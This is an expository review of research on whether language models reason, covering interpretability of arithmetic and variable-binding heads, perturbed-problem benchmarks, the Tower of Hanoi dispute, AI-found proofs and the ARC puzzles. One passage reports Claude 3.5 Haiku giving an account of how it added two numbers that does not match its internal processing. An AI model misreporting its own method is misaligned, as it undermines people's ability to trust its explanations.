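Rules of thumb can still apply widely. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated that the sum was near 92, separately worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and combined the two results to get 95. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 also responded in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. It helped the model work out that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. Replacing it with the feature for adding two numbers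 ending in 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

### Heads that handle variables

Sums are familiar, so a model can get many of them right using memorised patterns. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used a task where memorised links between words don't help. They gave Llama3-70B sequences of random tokens with the pattern ABA or ABB. For instance, after "lamp river lamp" and "cloud seven cloud", the model should complete "door green" with "door". If the examples had been "lamp river river" and "cloud seven seven", the answer would be "green". The model got 95 percent right.

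Three groups of attention heads did most of the work:

1. Early heads compare the tokens in each example and mark the last one by its role, A or B.
2. Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next.
3. Late heads find the token that has that role in the unfinished example.

To test this, the researchers built pairs of prompts in which the same token had role A in one and role B in the other. Copying the activity of the early or middle heads from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the answer for the other role. Knocking out the most important heads in any group quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas knocking out the least important heads in the same layers did so only when almost all of them were gone.

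This is close to the kind of rule Fodor and Pylyshyn said networks lacked, one that applies to whatever fills a role. The network learned it from text without anyone building it in, although Yang, Campbell and colleagues note that attention may have made it easier to learn. The roles aren't perfectly abstract, because the early and middle heads also carry some information about the particular tokens. The researchers suggest this could explain why the content of an argument affects a model's reasoning, as in belief bias.

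### Rules that appear after long training

A network can also switch from memorising to following a rule. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained a small transformer on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 invented entities and on many two-step combinations of those facts, like working out when Barack's wife was born from who she is and her birth year. After about 14,000 training steps, the network got over 99 percent of its training examples right but at most 9.2 percent of new combinations. When the researchers kept training it for about 50 times as long, it got almost all of the new combinations right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

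Inside the network, a two-step route had replaced memorised answers. The lower layers found the wife, and the upper layers found her birth year. Wang and colleagues attribute the switch to training, which slightly favours networks that store less. Memorising required storing all 40,000 facts and 273,600 combinations, while the two-step route needed at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items.

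Even after two million training steps, the network could not apply the rule to the 5 percent of facts that the researchers had kept out of all the training combinations. Its upper layers stored only the facts that had served as the second step of a combination in training. This is the kind of unsystematic thinking that Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted. But the network did succeed with held-back facts when the task was to compare two entities, for instance by age, because it could look up both in the same layers at the same time.

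Wang and colleagues shrank the gap in combining facts by making different layers share weights, so that one copy of a fact could serve for either step. Looping layers has the same effect, which may partly explain why Astra can follow longer chains.

### Many narrow rules or real intermediate steps?

A sceptic can accept all these findings and still see a forward pass as a large collection of shortcuts. On this view, researchers find neat steps because they look for them and publish the cases that worked. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) notes that it remains unclear whether models break a chained question into single steps or store the combined relation. A network could have learned "capital of the state containing" as a single relation and gone straight from Dallas to Austin.

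If the sceptic is right and the model has only stored a link from Dallas to Austin, replacing the middle step, Texas, with California should not change its answer. In the Claude models, such swaps changed the answer as intended on 54 to 70 percent of prompts, which is evidence against the sceptic in those cases. On the other prompts, the model may have taken a shortcut or the method may have missed the middle step.

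Another test is whether a model can combine facts that nobody had put together before, because it can't have stored the relation between them. The evidence is mixed. Results on Greenblatt's questions support the view that models use intermediate steps, while models' failure to combine two invented facts supports the sceptic.

Longer chains should also help to separate the readings. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examined a model trained to carry out intermediate steps in its hidden activity. The model formed the intermediate results of two- and three-step problems, but the researchers found only part of the chain when there were four or more steps.

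The readings are also compatible, since rules of thumb can produce an intermediate result that a later layer uses. The 21 in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 may well come from partial rules like those Nikankin and colleagues describe, and Opus 4.5 still doubled it. People doing long division also rely on memory for the individual steps.

### Does fast rule-following count as reasoning?

Evans and Stanovich accept that automatic processes can follow rules, so by their definition handling variables is not enough to make the ABA heads an example of Type 2 processing. The heads' processing would also have to depend on working memory and cognitive decoupling.

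Gurnee and colleagues found something that resembles working memory inside a single pass. Their method reads words from the middle layers, typically about 25 at a time, that account for less than a tenth of the activity. They call this set of words a workspace, after the theory of consciousness that Bengio drew on. When they suppressed its strongest contents in Sonnet 4.5, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, but the model could still classify sentiment, judge grammar and answer multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, probably because the text then held what the workspace otherwise would have.

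The model relied on the workspace for some uses of a fact but not others. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A single pass seems to include both automatic and flexible processing, so equating the whole pass with Type 1 is too simple.

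The evidence for decoupling is weaker. The model can work out one thing while writing another. When it was told to calculate 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the workspace. But that is different from reasoning from a premise it rejects. When the researchers replaced Texas with California, they supplied the false supposition themselves, and the model didn't have to keep it apart from what it knew. Qwen2.5-32B showed belief bias when it answered immediately, which suggests that single passes are poor at decoupling.

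Sloman's definition, which requires rules that work on variables, is easier to meet. The tokens in the ABA task were random, so the answer couldn't have come from their similarity or from their having appeared near each other before, and the heads come close to following a rule in his sense. The neurons that favour a range of results are harder to classify, because numbers in the same range are similar.

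In one case a network seemed to favour two answers at once, as Sloman thought people do. For (4 + 5) × 3, Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards saying "9" and passed the 9 on to the multiplication. Other features detected that the calculation wasn't finished, and the model suppressed the "9" and answered 27 without writing any steps.

People can answer correctly by intuition, and De Neys suggests that such intuitions come from practice. The grokked network is a rough parallel, because it learned the rule through practice that continued long after it had memorized its training examples. Anyone who counts a person's quick answer as reasoning therefore needs a reason other than speed to exclude the network's.

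A model's explanation of how it reached a quick answer can be as unreliable as its written reasoning. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but they had found no sign of that method in its internal activity.

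## Do models apply rules to unfamiliar problems?

A thinker who follows a rule should reach the right answer whatever names, numbers or setting a problem uses, while one who relies on association should do worse as problems become less familiar. Researchers test which of these a model resembles by altering problems it can already solve.

For example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. How many does he have? The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190.

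| Change | Altered problem | Correct answer | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and numbers | Priya picks 31, then 47, then twice Friday's number | 140 | None |
| An irrelevant remark | Five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average | 190 | 185 |
| The rule | Give Oliver's total in base 9 | 231 | 190 |

The version with the smaller kiwis comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

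### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM 2 on eleven familiar tasks and on a version of each with one rule changed. In the changed versions, the models had to add in base 9, judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and run programs in a language that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. In base 9, 27 + 62 is 100, because 7 and 2 make nine, which is written as 0 with 1 carried, and 2, 6 and the carried 1 make nine again.

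A model could fail such a task because it ignored the new rule, so the researchers also asked easier questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually got these right, but it and the other models still did much worse on the changed tasks than on the ordinary ones. In some settings, accuracy at addition fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. When GPT-3.5 had to draw objects flipped or rotated, the share of its drawing programs with valid code fell from 99 percent to between 62 and 75 percent.

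The models also did better with more common rules. They added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. Giving them up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap with base 10 for most bases but didn't close it. Still, the models usually beat chance on the changed tasks, and those that did better on the ordinary version tended to do better on the changed one. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting coexist in the models.

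They admit that some of the changed tasks may simply be harder. Base 11 has an extra digit, and a musician asked for a note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall the tune in its usual key and then convert it. They also suggest that people could handle the changed rules given enough time, but offer no data. Belief bias shows that people depend on content in other tasks, so a drop in performance on altered problems doesn't prove that a thinker has no rule.

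### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

In the dispute over analogies, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of the paper's analogy problems, including letter puzzles. For example, if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" becomes "i j k m", because the last letter moves forward by one.

*Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) tests people and GPT models on letter-string puzzles in made-up alphabets. In an alphabet that runs x, k, w, b, f, t, r, j, v, a, if "x k w b" becomes "x k w f", then "t r j v" becomes "t r j a", because a comes after v. Someone using the ordinary alphabet would answer "t r j w". People's accuracy stayed high on the altered puzzles, but the GPT models' accuracy fell sharply.

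Webb and colleagues replied that the models had trouble finding a letter's position in an unfamiliar list, which is a kind of counting. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code to do the counting solved the altered puzzles about as well as people. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rule, but it needed code to apply a rule that people applied unaided. Llama3-70B's success with ABA and ABB patterns of random tokens favours the view that networks can learn general patterns.

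### Probable and improbable answers

A language model learns by predicting text, so it may favour probable answers even when a task has only one correct answer. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) tested this using a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words, and 13 percent when it was an improbable one.

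The same group later tested o1, an early reasoning model, which decoded 92 percent of the most probable messages and 47 percent of the least probable. Training to reason had raised accuracy a great deal, but the model still did much worse on improbable messages.

This sensitivity isn't always a fault. A person reading bad handwriting also guesses words from context, and does worse when the words are unrelated. But the cipher's rule fully determines the answer, so a thinker who applied it perfectly would gain nothing from knowing which sentences are common.

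### Names, numbers and irrelevant remarks

Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular test of school arithmetic, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They also wrote longer versions with extra conditions, and versions with an irrelevant remark. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
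|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers made little difference to the stronger models. When Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the drops in score were larger than chance would produce, they treated each model's score on the original questions as exact. But o1-preview's score of 96 out of 100 could easily have been about 4 points higher or lower with different questions, and its drop was only 3.3 points. Critics proposed a test that allows for this uncertainty. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but they don't share those assumptions.

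The extra conditions add steps to the calculation. In one question, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $6 + $25 = $31. The longest version adds a rate of $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and a 25 percent discount on bills over $10, so the total is $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24 before the discount and $18 after it. A careful person would also make more mistakes on the longer version.

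The errors caused by irrelevant remarks are the strongest evidence of association, because the remarks add no steps to the solution. Most models did no better even after seeing eight solved versions of the same question without the remark. In another example, ten loaves cost $9 each and ten muffins cost $3 each, so the loaves cost $60 more. The question also includes a plan to donate three loaves and two muffins, and both o1 models subtracted the donated items and answered $39. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models turn statements into operations because similar statements in their training text required operations.

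The researchers didn't test people, although they write that a school pupil who understood the mathematics wouldn't vary so much. Word problems rarely contain useless facts, so pupils learn to use every number they see. Subtracting the small kiwis may come from this habit, which usually works. If so, the question is a conflict problem like the bat and ball. o1-preview, the newest model in the table, did best on these questions but still got almost a quarter of them wrong.

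### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, another Apple team that included some of the same researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which tested models on puzzles that could be made steadily larger without changing the rules. The team compared the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with versions that answered without long reasoning, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and a program checked every move.

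The Tower of Hanoi is the best known of the puzzles. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and then moves the others on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

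| Puzzle | Task | Where reasoning models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks | 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap two rows of checkers by sliding and jumping | 4 checkers a side (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents, never leaving an actor with a rival's agent unless their own is there | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 30 blocks, for DeepSeek-R1 |

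On small puzzles, the versions without long reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but both scored close to zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought, but the chains got shorter near the size at which scores collapsed, even though the models had plenty of tokens left.

The researchers then put the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. Their accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before, and the same happened with Checker Jumping. System 2 is supposed to be good at carrying out a known rule step by step, but the models couldn't do it reliably.

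Claude's mistakes also seemed to depend on familiarity. It could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues thought the web probably contains few large River Crossing puzzles. Sceptics thought the results confirmed an older criticism. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, argued that reasoning models still couldn't reason reliably beyond the kinds of problem in their training text.

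### Output limits and an impossible puzzle

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, raised several objections. The most damaging was that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the experiment had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles.

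Lawsen also argued that the models cut their answers short. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". A move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens, so a full answer takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13, and only the second is over the limit. But most models failed before nine disks, where a full answer takes about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen accepted that the models failed well before the limit and suggested that they had misjudged how many tokens they could use.

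When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. This is evidence that the models knew the rule, but only weak evidence that they could work it out, because a model could have memorised the program, which is a standard exercise.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles and the Towers of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. They replied that models had already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved, and that the first wrong move usually came early. In the Towers of Hanoi with ten disks, it came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves, so the models hadn't simply run out of space to write their answers.

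Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times at each size. To keep each answer short, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies took turns, they did worse, often moving disks back and forth without finishing.

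In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That version is long but simple, since one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, which takes 197 trips. A version with only five pairs and a boat for three was the hardest, because very few sequences of trips are safe. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. The reruns support Shojaee and colleagues on the Tower of Hanoi and Lawsen on River Crossing.

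### Small errors in long answers

A model that knows a rule can still fail on long problems. Even if it makes each move correctly 99.9 percent of the time, its chance of making a mistake grows with the number of moves, and a single mistake ruins the answer.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The score falls from nearly perfect to nearly zero even though the model works the same way throughout. More recently, in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles and again found sharp drops beyond certain puzzle sizes, often of more than 50 points. They proposed that accuracy would decline gradually if a model were really reasoning, and that a sudden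 collapse points to pattern matching. But they note that a small chance of error at each step compounds into a sharp collapse, so the shape of the curve isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

A constant error rate doesn't fit everything, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small inaccuracies in attention build up as the text gets longer, until one is large enough to produce a wrong token. In their formula, accuracy depends on the length of the task, c, a noise rate, r, and the number of ways in which the model is likely to go wrong, q. When q is 2, the formula reduces to

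accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

Raju and Netrapalli offer a formula for accuracy as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. When its parameter r is 0.0001, the formula predicts accuracy of 98 percent at length 50, 63 percent at 100 and 22 percent at 200. They gave eight tasks to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The formula fitted the results well on most of the tasks but failed completely in one case.

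If small errors are the problem, catching them should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to a model produced each move, with only the information needed for that move. The system asked repeatedly until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If a model is right with probability p and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the right answer wins with probability

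pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, about one move in a million is wrong, and the whole solution has a 34 percent chance of having no errors. With k = 4, that chance rises to 99 percent.

Fairly small models without long reasoning were enough, but people had divided the task into steps, and the surrounding program kept track of the disks between calls. The result shows that models can apply the rule for a single move very reliably when something else handles the planning and record-keeping. A person who wrote out 1,023 moves by hand would probably make a mistake too, and nobody would conclude that they didn't understand the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues had no human comparison group, so nobody knows how much worse than people the models were.

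Reasoning makes a large difference to newer models. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 solved 69.9 percent of a set of "deep puzzles" with reasoning off and all of them with maximum reasoning, while GPT-5.6 Luna went from 24.4 to 98.1 percent. Since these puzzles didn't grow step by step as Apple's did, the scores don't show where the newer models would start to fail.

### Did the models give up?

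The shrinking chains of thought may have a human parallel. *Not an Illusion but a Manifestation* (2025) argues that a reasoning model near its limit behaves like a person who withdraws effort from a hopeless task. In 1966 Kahneman and Jackson Beatty measured the pupils of people memorising strings of digits, because pupils widen with mental effort. The pupils widened as the strings grew to about six or seven digits, then narrowed when the strings got longer still. A model's chain of thought lengthens and shortens in a similar way as problems get harder. On this view, the collapse is a sensible response to limited resources, and dual-process theory predicts it.

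The article proposes a hypothesis and reports no new experiment. Two curves of the same shape can have different causes, and Lawsen suggests a simpler cause, which is that a model shortens an answer when it predicts the answer will be too long.

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared people with open reasoning models using published data from three other kinds of task. On visual puzzles, people who solved a puzzle had spent about 27 percent longer on it than people who failed the same one, and some who failed had made few moves before stopping. When models failed, their chains of thought tended to be longer and contain more phrases such as "wait". The results were similar on intuitive problems, but on relational reasoning they depended on the method of analysis. People sometimes gave up, while models tended to continue without making progress. Because the study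 compared attempts at the same problem, it doesn't rule out that models give up on problems far beyond their ability, but it is evidence against the idea that they generally disengage as people do.

### Proofs that nobody had written

Only the alteration in an altered problem is new, so a model's training data may have included something similar. Problems that mathematicians haven't solved are a harder test, because nobody has written down the answer.

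In one recent example, an internal Anthropic model produced a proof about 3SUM, the problem of finding out whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could be substantially faster. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the model's proof, and the version they published in October 2026 refutes that assumption by showing that the exponent can be 1.9992. For a million numbers, this saves only about 1 percent of the steps, ignoring overhead. The same paper lowers the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995.

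In November the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The theorem implies that a quantum computer usually can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The company's system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof checker Lean has verified it, and Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, reports that human experts have read and understood the proof.

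Neither system could have recited these answers. The 3SUM result also counts against the idea that models only continue text in the most typical way. The papers in a model's training text would have treated the hypothesis as a working assumption, so the typical continuation was that it holds. As in a conflict problem, the tempting answer was wrong, and here the people who wrote the training text had accepted it. Someone may have told the model to look for a refutation, which would have made that answer less tempting, but the model still had to find one.

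The proofs follow rules. An argument about every possible list of numbers has to use variables, and similarity to lists seen before can't justify it. A finished proof is therefore not associative by Gigerenzer and Regier's strict definition.

A proof omits the failed attempts, so it can't show how much of the work was insight and how much was trial and error. The systems could have used association to choose which known technique to try, as mathematicians often do, and then slower checking to discard the bad ideas. Checking can also make an unreliable process reliable, as voting did for the Tower of Hanoi. If that happened here, the reasoning would belong to the whole system, including the checker and any people who chose the problem or guided the search, and a single forward pass might do little more than propose ideas.

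The proofs also come from non-public models far stronger than those that made mistakes on the kiwi and cipher problems, so they reveal little about what GPT-4 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet was doing. They don't guarantee that the newest models are reliable on easy problems either. GPT-6 Astra, for example, still fails most sudoku puzzles when it can't write out its steps. Altered problems remain useful for finding such gaps, but the proofs refute the stronger claim that a network trained mainly on text can't get beyond what the text contains.

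## What do the ARC puzzles show about abstraction?

The altered problems mostly tested whether a model could apply a rule it already knew or had just been told. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) tests abstraction, which is finding a rule common to different cases and applying it to a new one. Each puzzle has its own unstated rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and must produce the missing half of another pair.

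### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet (2019) introduced the ARC puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence because developers can produce it by writing their own knowledge into a program or by training the program on as much data as the task needs. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 played the equivalent of 45,000 years of games against itself and could beat champions, but ordinary teams found ways to beat it within days of its public release.

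Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills. In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system over a range of tasks T is

I = average over T of [ω θ Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)]

Here θ is the skill level the system has to reach on a task, and ω is how much that task counts. The sum runs over the courses of training C that would get the system to that level, each weighted by its probability p(C). The important part is the fraction, where GD is generalization difficulty, or how far the task goes beyond the training examples. P is the relevant knowledge the system had at the start (its priors), and E is the relevant information it gained from experience.

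Chollet measured all three by the length of computer programs. For generalization difficulty, the formula is

GD = H(S | S_train) / H(S)

where H(S) is the length of the shortest program that solves the whole task, and H(S | S_train) is the length still needed by someone who already has the shortest program that best fits the training examples. Suppose the full solution takes 1,000 bits, and the training solution leaves 600 of them to find. Then GD is 0.6. A system that starts with 100 relevant bits and gains 200 from experience has P = 0.1 and E = 0.2, which gives 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. Another system that needs 500 bits of experience to reach the same skill gets 0.6 / 0.6 = 1.

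No general method can calculate the length of the shortest program, so nobody can apply the formula directly. ARC approximates it by keeping the denominator small. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, that agents have goals, and that things can be counted or lie inside one another, and they give a solver only about three examples. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it.

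### Abstraction by similarity and by program

Chollet distinguished two kinds of abstraction in later lectures and in his deep learning textbook. Value-centric abstraction compares things by continuous distance. A new photograph counts as a cat because it is close to other photographs of cats. Program-centric abstraction matches things that have exactly the same structure. Doubling a recipe and doubling an invoice follow the same program, although recipes and invoices have little else in common.

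Chollet linked value-centric abstraction to perception, intuition and System 1, and program-centric abstraction to planning, step-by-step reasoning and System 2. He thought transformers were good at the first kind of abstraction and poor at the second. People combine the two, and he wanted machines to do the same by having a neural network suggest which programs to try, much as the apprentice guides the search in Expert Iteration.

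The distinction resembles Sloman's between association and rules, and it has the same weakness. Abstraction doesn't show that a system deliberated, because a system can find a program-like rule quickly and without deliberating, as Llama3-70B did with the ABA patterns.

### One puzzle, step by step

Joffe and Eliasmith (2025), in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, illustrate ARC with a puzzle in which grey lines divide a black grid into squares. Each square has one coloured cell at its centre. Language models usually receive such grids as numbers, with 0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green and 5 for grey. A strip of the puzzle might look like this:

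```
Before                   After
0 0 0 5 0 0 0 5 0 0 0    6 6 6 5 8 8 8 5 7 7 7
0 1 0 5 0 3 0 5 0 2 0    6 6 6 5 8 8 8 5 7 7 7
0 0 0 5 0 0 0 5 0 0 0    6 6 6 5 8 8 8 5 7 7 7
```

A person might solve it as follows:

1. The grey lines stay where they are, so they are probably borders.
2. Each square ends up a single colour. The obvious guess is that the centre colour spreads, but a blue centre gives a pink square, so that guess is wrong.
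3. Perhaps each centre colour stands for another colour. Blue gives pink, green gives cyan and red gives orange, and this holds in every example.
4. In the test grid, the solver reads each centre and fills its square with the matching colour.

In steps 2 and 3, the solver deliberates briefly, supposing a rule, working out what it would produce, and dropping it when its output doesn't match the examples. Noticing the borders in step 1 is closer to perception.

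Adding five to the colour code of the centre also gives the right grid every time, though no person looking at the colours would think of that rule. Pink is 6, cyan is 8 and orange is 7, and a yellow centre (4) turns purple (9). But the codes are arbitrary, and if someone renumbered the colours, the puzzle would look the same to a person and the rule would fail.

### ARC-AGI-1: from program search to o3

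The first set, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 400 training puzzles, 400 public evaluation puzzles and 200 that Chollet kept private. An answer is correct only if every cell matches. Joffe and Eliasmith give an estimate of 85 percent for human performance. In 2024 Solim LeGris and colleagues measured an average human score of about 64 percent on the public evaluation puzzles, though nearly every puzzle was solved by someone.

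In the first contest, in 2020, the best program solved about 20 percent of the puzzles. Its author, Johan Wind, had written 142 operations on grids, such as cropping or reflecting, and the program tried chains of up to four until one reproduced the examples. There are about 400 million such chains, so the program had to skip most of them. OpenAI's GPT-3, which came out the same year, scored zero.

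By late 2024 the best contest entries scored over 50 percent, using a method called test-time training. Before answering a puzzle, the program rotates, reflects and recolours the puzzle's examples to make many more, then adjusts the weights of a neural network on them. Three examples in eight orientations make 24, even before recolouring. The network is therefore slightly different for every puzzle, which is a way of learning a rule without writing it down.

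That December, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent on puzzles whose answers had never been public, and 87.5 percent with about 172 times the computing power. The cheaper run cost about $20 a puzzle by the first estimate and ten times that by a later one. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough. He guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of thought as if they were programs in ordinary language, but OpenAI hadn't published how the model worked.

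A model can do fairly well on ARC-AGI-1 without writing out any reasoning. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained only on ARC puzzles, including the examples from the evaluation puzzles but not their test answers. Training takes an hour and a half on one graphics card. The model gets only 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the refinement loop

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contests, announced ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. The grids look the same, but the designers left out puzzles that brute-force search could solve and wrote more that need several rules at once. People who tried them averaged about 60 percent, though according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), untrained people can solve every puzzle in the set. At first, language models without long reasoning scored about zero, and reasoning models scored only a few percent.

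Contest entries run offline on limited hardware, so their scores are a better measure of efficiency than those of the large commercial models. The 2025 winner, the team NVARC, scored 24 percent at 20 cents a puzzle. ARC Prize called 2025 the year of the refinement loop, a method in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples, and uses the mistakes to write a better one. ARC suits this method unusually well because a system can test a candidate rule on the examples before using it.

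*The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the start-up Poetiq scored 75 percent on the public puzzles in December 2025, for under $8 per puzzle, by building its own reasoning procedure around GPT-5.2. Two months later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 percent, according to IntuitionLabs.

The offline programs caught up within a year. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25 percent on the private puzzles, and that four teams passed the 85 percent needed for the grand prize. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard, five times Vakde's score, although the two were tested on different puzzles. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports Chen's score.

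*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry. Several copies of an open language model each wrote and tested programs to turn the "before" grid into the "after" grid. Another agent then inspected their solutions and revised the answers. The entry scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard, running on four modest graphics cards for twelve hours. After six years, the method had returned to program search, but a language model now wrote the programs, which could use anything a programming language can express instead of only Wind's 142 operations.

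### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, announced on 25 March 2026, replaces the grids with short turn-based games. A player gets no instructions or stated goal and has to work out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with people. Human testers could solve every game. At launch, the best commercial model scored 0.3 percent.

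Some of this gap came from limits on what the model could remember. A model plays through a harness, the software that passes it the state of the game and sends back its moves. The standard harness kept only the notes that the model chose to carry forward and discarded the rest of its reasoning. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score once it could keep its reasoning between moves and compress long histories. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that a more elaborate agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score on the public games from 30 to 100 percent.

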